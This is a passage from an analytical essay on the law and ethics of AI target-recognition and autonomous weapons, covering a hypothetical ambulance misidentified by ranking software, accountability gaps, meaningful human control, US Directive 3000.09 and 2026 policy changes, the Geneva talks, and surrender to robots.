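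The Protocol gives no numerical values for these duties, such as a probability above which an object counts as hostile or the number of civilian deaths that a given military gain would justify. An army that writes such values into ranking software therefore has to defend them as its own choices. The Protocol does require attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and a 0.6 probability that the person is hostile leaves a great deal of doubt.

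### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a legal review whenever the armed forces acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

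Legal review of a rifle rarely has to consider where soldiers will use it, but review of learned software does, because recognition that works in a desert may fail in a town. A useful review would therefore approve the software only for stated operating conditions, and lawyers would review it again after any retraining that changes what it recognizes.

Lawyers are under pressure to review weapons faster. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That seems manageable for a jammer similar to one that lawyers have already studied, but a review of target-recognition software in that time would depend almost entirely on how good the test results were.

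### An ambulance at the top of the list

A two-person crew is moving along a road at dusk, and the commander is also driving. The software detects three vehicles. It mistakes one, an ambulance with two wounded people inside, for a rocket launcher, gives it a 0.8 probability of being hostile and ranks it first. The gunner touches the picture, sees a blurred, boxy shape in infrared and accepts the recommended round. The commander glances at the screen and gives the order to fire.

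Ambulances have special protection. They lose it only if someone uses them to harm the enemy, and then normally only after a warning. This one carried a red cross, but the paint was the same temperature as the metal around it, so the cross did not show in infrared. An annex to the Protocol recommends black primer under the red paint to help infrared instruments pick out the emblem.

The gunner had a duty to check the target properly, as far as was feasible. If nobody was shooting and the vehicle was driving away, the gunner could have switched to a daylight camera or waited for a better view. Under fire, the legal duty would be less demanding. In either case, the label was only one piece of evidence, and the software estimated a one in five chance that it was wrong about hostility.

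The vehicle commander gave the order, so the same duty applied to the commander, who also had to judge whether the crew could check anything properly while one of them was driving. Stopping behind cover for half a minute might have been enough for a proper check.

The planner, perhaps an operations officer at battalion headquarters, may have had the best chance to prevent the attack, with hours to prepare rather than the few seconds the two soldiers had. Headquarters could have known that ambulances used the road every evening. The planner was responsible for telling the crew this, setting a restricted zone around the route, and deciding whether the ranking software should be used there at all.

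The developer had a duty to tell the army what the software could not do, including that its training images contained no ambulances. The law of war has few rules for companies, and American courts often protect a contractor that followed government specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about. Government programme offices share the developer's duty. For a report in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, so the answers may improve.

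Developers are also losing power to correct mistakes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, or materially modify without government approval, an AI system that American forces depend on. If a developer discovers after delivery that its software confuses ambulances with launchers, it can warn the army, but the army decides whether to keep using the software and should therefore bear more of the responsibility.

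The state must conduct a legal review, training and realistic tests. It is also responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

### Why there may be no criminal

A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a launcher has usually not committed a war crime, because that requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, reasoning that the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital. The attack involved no ranking software, so such gaps in accountability can arise without AI.

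Command responsibility does not close the gap in accountability. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This requires a crime by a subordinate, but an honest mistake is not a crime and software cannot commit one.

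Commanders still answer for their own decisions. If a battalion commander read two reports that the software had ranked ambulances as launchers, and left it running without a warning, the commander would be responsible for failing to take precautions. Armies have written little guidance for units on such decisions. The Cove has published five draft procedures to encourage work not yet done in formal Australian doctrine.

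A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability. *War Torts* (2016), by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, proposes that states compensate victims of serious harm by autonomous weapons in much the same way, whether or not anyone was at fault. This would give states a reason to buy safer weapons, though an army with a large budget might treat the payments as a running cost.

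### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that some weapons would leave nobody who could fairly take the blame. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. A highly autonomous weapon makes choices that its makers and users cannot fully predict or control.
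3. Blaming the programmers is unfair if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it learned to act in ways they did not intend.
4. Blaming the commander is unfair if the commander could not control which targets the weapon chose.
5. Blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer punishment.
6. Nobody can therefore fairly bear responsibility, and using the weapon is wrong.

Most critics attack the fourth premise. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that its choices are unpredictable has risked other people's lives, and people are often to blame for risks they chose to take. Sparrow accepts this for ordinary weapons that sometimes miss, but thinks blaming the commander becomes less fair as more of the choice passes to the machine. Marcus Schulzke replies in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armies already divide responsibility among many people,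 including those who set the limits within which others act. In the ambulance case, that would put much of the blame on the planner and the officials who approved the software.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller challenge the first premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argue that the moral question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design to ensure that it does. A well-built bridge can collapse in an extraordinary flood through no one's fault. A weapon's failure is comparable only if someone has measured its failure rate and chosen an acceptable level, and armies have published little evidence that they have done either for target-recognition software.

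Sparrow's argument is weaker against a vehicle that only recommends targets, because the gunner and commander make the choice. But the wrong people may still be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A court might punish the gunner for a mistake made under the four-second limit without questioning the people who set it.

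### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to describe what is missing when a person merely presses a button. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly, with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people in charge of it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for the result.

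The ambulance attack fails the tracking condition, because the target being an ambulance is a decisive reason not to shoot and the software could not respond to it. It may also fail the tracing condition, if the developer knew about the missing images and the crew did not. A gun could meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot, for example if a well-informed commander allowed it to intercept incoming missiles above an empty plain.

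*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) treats meaningful human control as one safeguard alongside design constraints and oversight throughout a system's life. This combination is more useful than the phrase "meaningful human control" alone, which is so vague that governments can agree on it and still disagree about a particular weapon.

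### Directive 3000.09

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the 2023 directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Among other things, they check that the weapon will stay within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it cannot, it will stop or request further operator input.

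Applied to combat vehicles, the rules work like this:

| What the vehicle does | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Ranks targets, and a soldier selects each one | No |
| Ranks targets, but also has a mode in which it is meant to select and fire by itself | Yes |
| Shoots down attacking drones by itself to protect its crew, who can stop it | No |
| Fires by itself at soldiers on foot, and its crew can stop it | Yes |

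An operator can also select a particular formation of enemy tanks and let the weapon engage them. Selecting every tank of a certain model would not count as choosing a target, because a model is a general class.

A vehicle that avoids the senior review still needs realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators and a design that allows human judgement. Avoiding the senior review mainly removes a second opinion from outside the armed service that wants the weapon.

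Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it, and in 2023 officials would not discuss particular systems, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has legislated on notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

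### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. In a new chapter on the future, it describes current practice as having a human in the loop and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a June Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. According to the chapter, faster warfare and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

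"Actions" could include moving a sensor as well as firing a gun, and the chapter is about the future, so it does not authorize anyone to use such a weapon today. The same document warns against over-reliance on AI and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Still, the document suggests that military planners expect this to change.

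In a memorandum on June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum requests AI that is "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor the system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition. The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable, but that passage concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, and does not establish who is responsible for a mistaken attack.

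The deadline passed on September 3. No new directive had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report. None seems to have been published since, so the 2023 text remains the public statement of the policy. Gallego asked the defence secretary what safeguards would apply if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

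Other signs point towards looser rules. A January memo on AI "apparently removed" a requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The group campaigns against fully autonomous weapons, and a memo that omits a requirement does not necessarily cancel a directive that contains it. The same month, the defence secretary ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin work by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous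 Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Britain, Israel, Ukraine, Russia and China

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its adversaries will not observe the same limits. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) says officials are considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, but the 2022 wording is looser than that. Carns told the Financial Times that his remarks did not contradict the 2022 policy, according to the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana* reports that Britain had recently told a UN body it had no autonomous weapons outside human oversight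 and no plans to develop them.

Israel has argued in Geneva that existing law is sufficient and that human judgement will remain part of using such weapons. Russia takes a similar view of existing law, opposes a binding treaty, and wants each state to decide how to keep its weapons under control.

Ukraine's practice is clearer than its declared policy. Its Saker Scout drone can recognize and attack preset types of military target, and Semafor reports that Ukrainian drones increasingly select their own targets when jamming cuts the link to their operators. Ukraine belongs to the Protocol, so it must review new weapons and check targets when using these drones, including in wartime.

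Since 2018, China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its position paper defined them very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon must be able to learn beyond what people expect and be impossible to stop once started, so the ban would not cover a combat vehicle with a working stop button.

In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let advanced systems alone decide on major operations. According to Sky News Arabia, Bessent described no written text, definition of a major operation or means of verification. The limit on major operations would probably not apply to a single tank firing on a truck.

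### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, would have banned the use of autonomous weapons against civilians and restated the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

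The expert group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. The report kept a description of the weapons and the need for human judgement and control, but dropped references to ethics, design, predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). According to RTVI's summary, American and Russian diplomats also removed a requirement for a human to check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged states to keep the wording on predictability because it puts the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The legal force of the remaining language is disputed. Türkiye stated for the record that references to human control create no new legal standard, according to a United Nations transcript.

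A review conference in Geneva then met from November 16 and ended early on November 21. States agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it will be binding. Before the conference, seven states led by Brazil and Austria had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before, Anews reports.

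Any member can block a treaty, even one with broad support. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would probably produce stronger rules, but ones that don't cover several of the armies most likely to field these weapons.

### Does a machine that only recommends escape the rules?

Most of these proposals cover weapons that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says this is how autonomous weapons are usually described. A vehicle that finds a target, ranks it first, aims the gun and waits for approval falls outside that description only because a person must approve the shot. The Red Cross has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and for the others to be limited to targets that are military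 by nature, such as tanks (ICRC), but neither measure would have covered the crew that hit the ambulance.

It makes sense to draw the line here because an identifiable person made the decision and existing law already binds that person. A definition that included every aid to targeting could also cover a laser rangefinder, and states would be unlikely to accept it because they already struggle to agree on robots.

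But drawing the line at human approval assumes that the person makes a real decision, and crews with little time and no independent information may approve whatever the system shows them. An army could also easily cross the line later by removing the approval step, as Stuart Russell warned about ATLAS. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself be treated as a weapon system, whatever gun or drone it controls.

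The line is therefore reasonable for deciding what to ban, but a poor guide to what needs outside scrutiny. A better rule would give a vehicle the lighter treatment only if its army could show, with trial data, that crews reject most wrong recommendations in the time they would have in combat. It would also require ranking software to record what it showed the crew and for how long. In the ambulance case, investigators would need that record to determine whether the gunner was careless or the screen was misleading.

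### How does someone surrender to a robot?

Nobody may attack a person who clearly shows an intention to surrender and neither fights on nor tries to escape. The same protection covers people too badly wounded to defend themselves. Commanders may not order that there be no survivors. These rules apply even if the attacker is watching a screen 20 km away.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered by waving white cloths at an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship. This worked because a person was watching the video, as in the later surrender to a Ukrainian ground robot. Since 2022, Ukraine has published instructions for Russian soldiers on surrendering to a drone and following it to Ukrainian lines.

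The Pentagon's law of war manual recognizes a surrender only if it is genuine, clear and unconditional, and if the other side can feasibly accept it. Robots cannot search or guard prisoners, so a loose reading of the last condition would let an army avoid the duty to accept surrenders by sending only machines. The Protocol handles this better. It requires soldiers who capture people in unusual conditions and cannot evacuate them to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety, so being unable to hold prisoners is no excuse for killing them.

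With aided targeting, a gunner could miss a surrender, because ATLAS shows each detection as a still picture and the person may raise their hands after it was taken. The gunner has to check the live view before firing, and a rule that rewards speed makes this check easier to skip. A loudspeaker would also help, since a person facing a silent gun turret cannot know whether anyone has seen their white flag.

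A gun that selects its own targets would have to recognize surrender without human help. None of the recognition studies described earlier tested this ability, which is a strong argument for the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Some surrenders are false, and pretending to surrender in order to attack is a crime. Soldiers on foot may have to risk their lives when judging whether a surrender is real. If nobody is aboard the vehicle and no friendly troops are nearby, trusting a false surrender endangers only the vehicle, so the operator can usually hold fire and wait.
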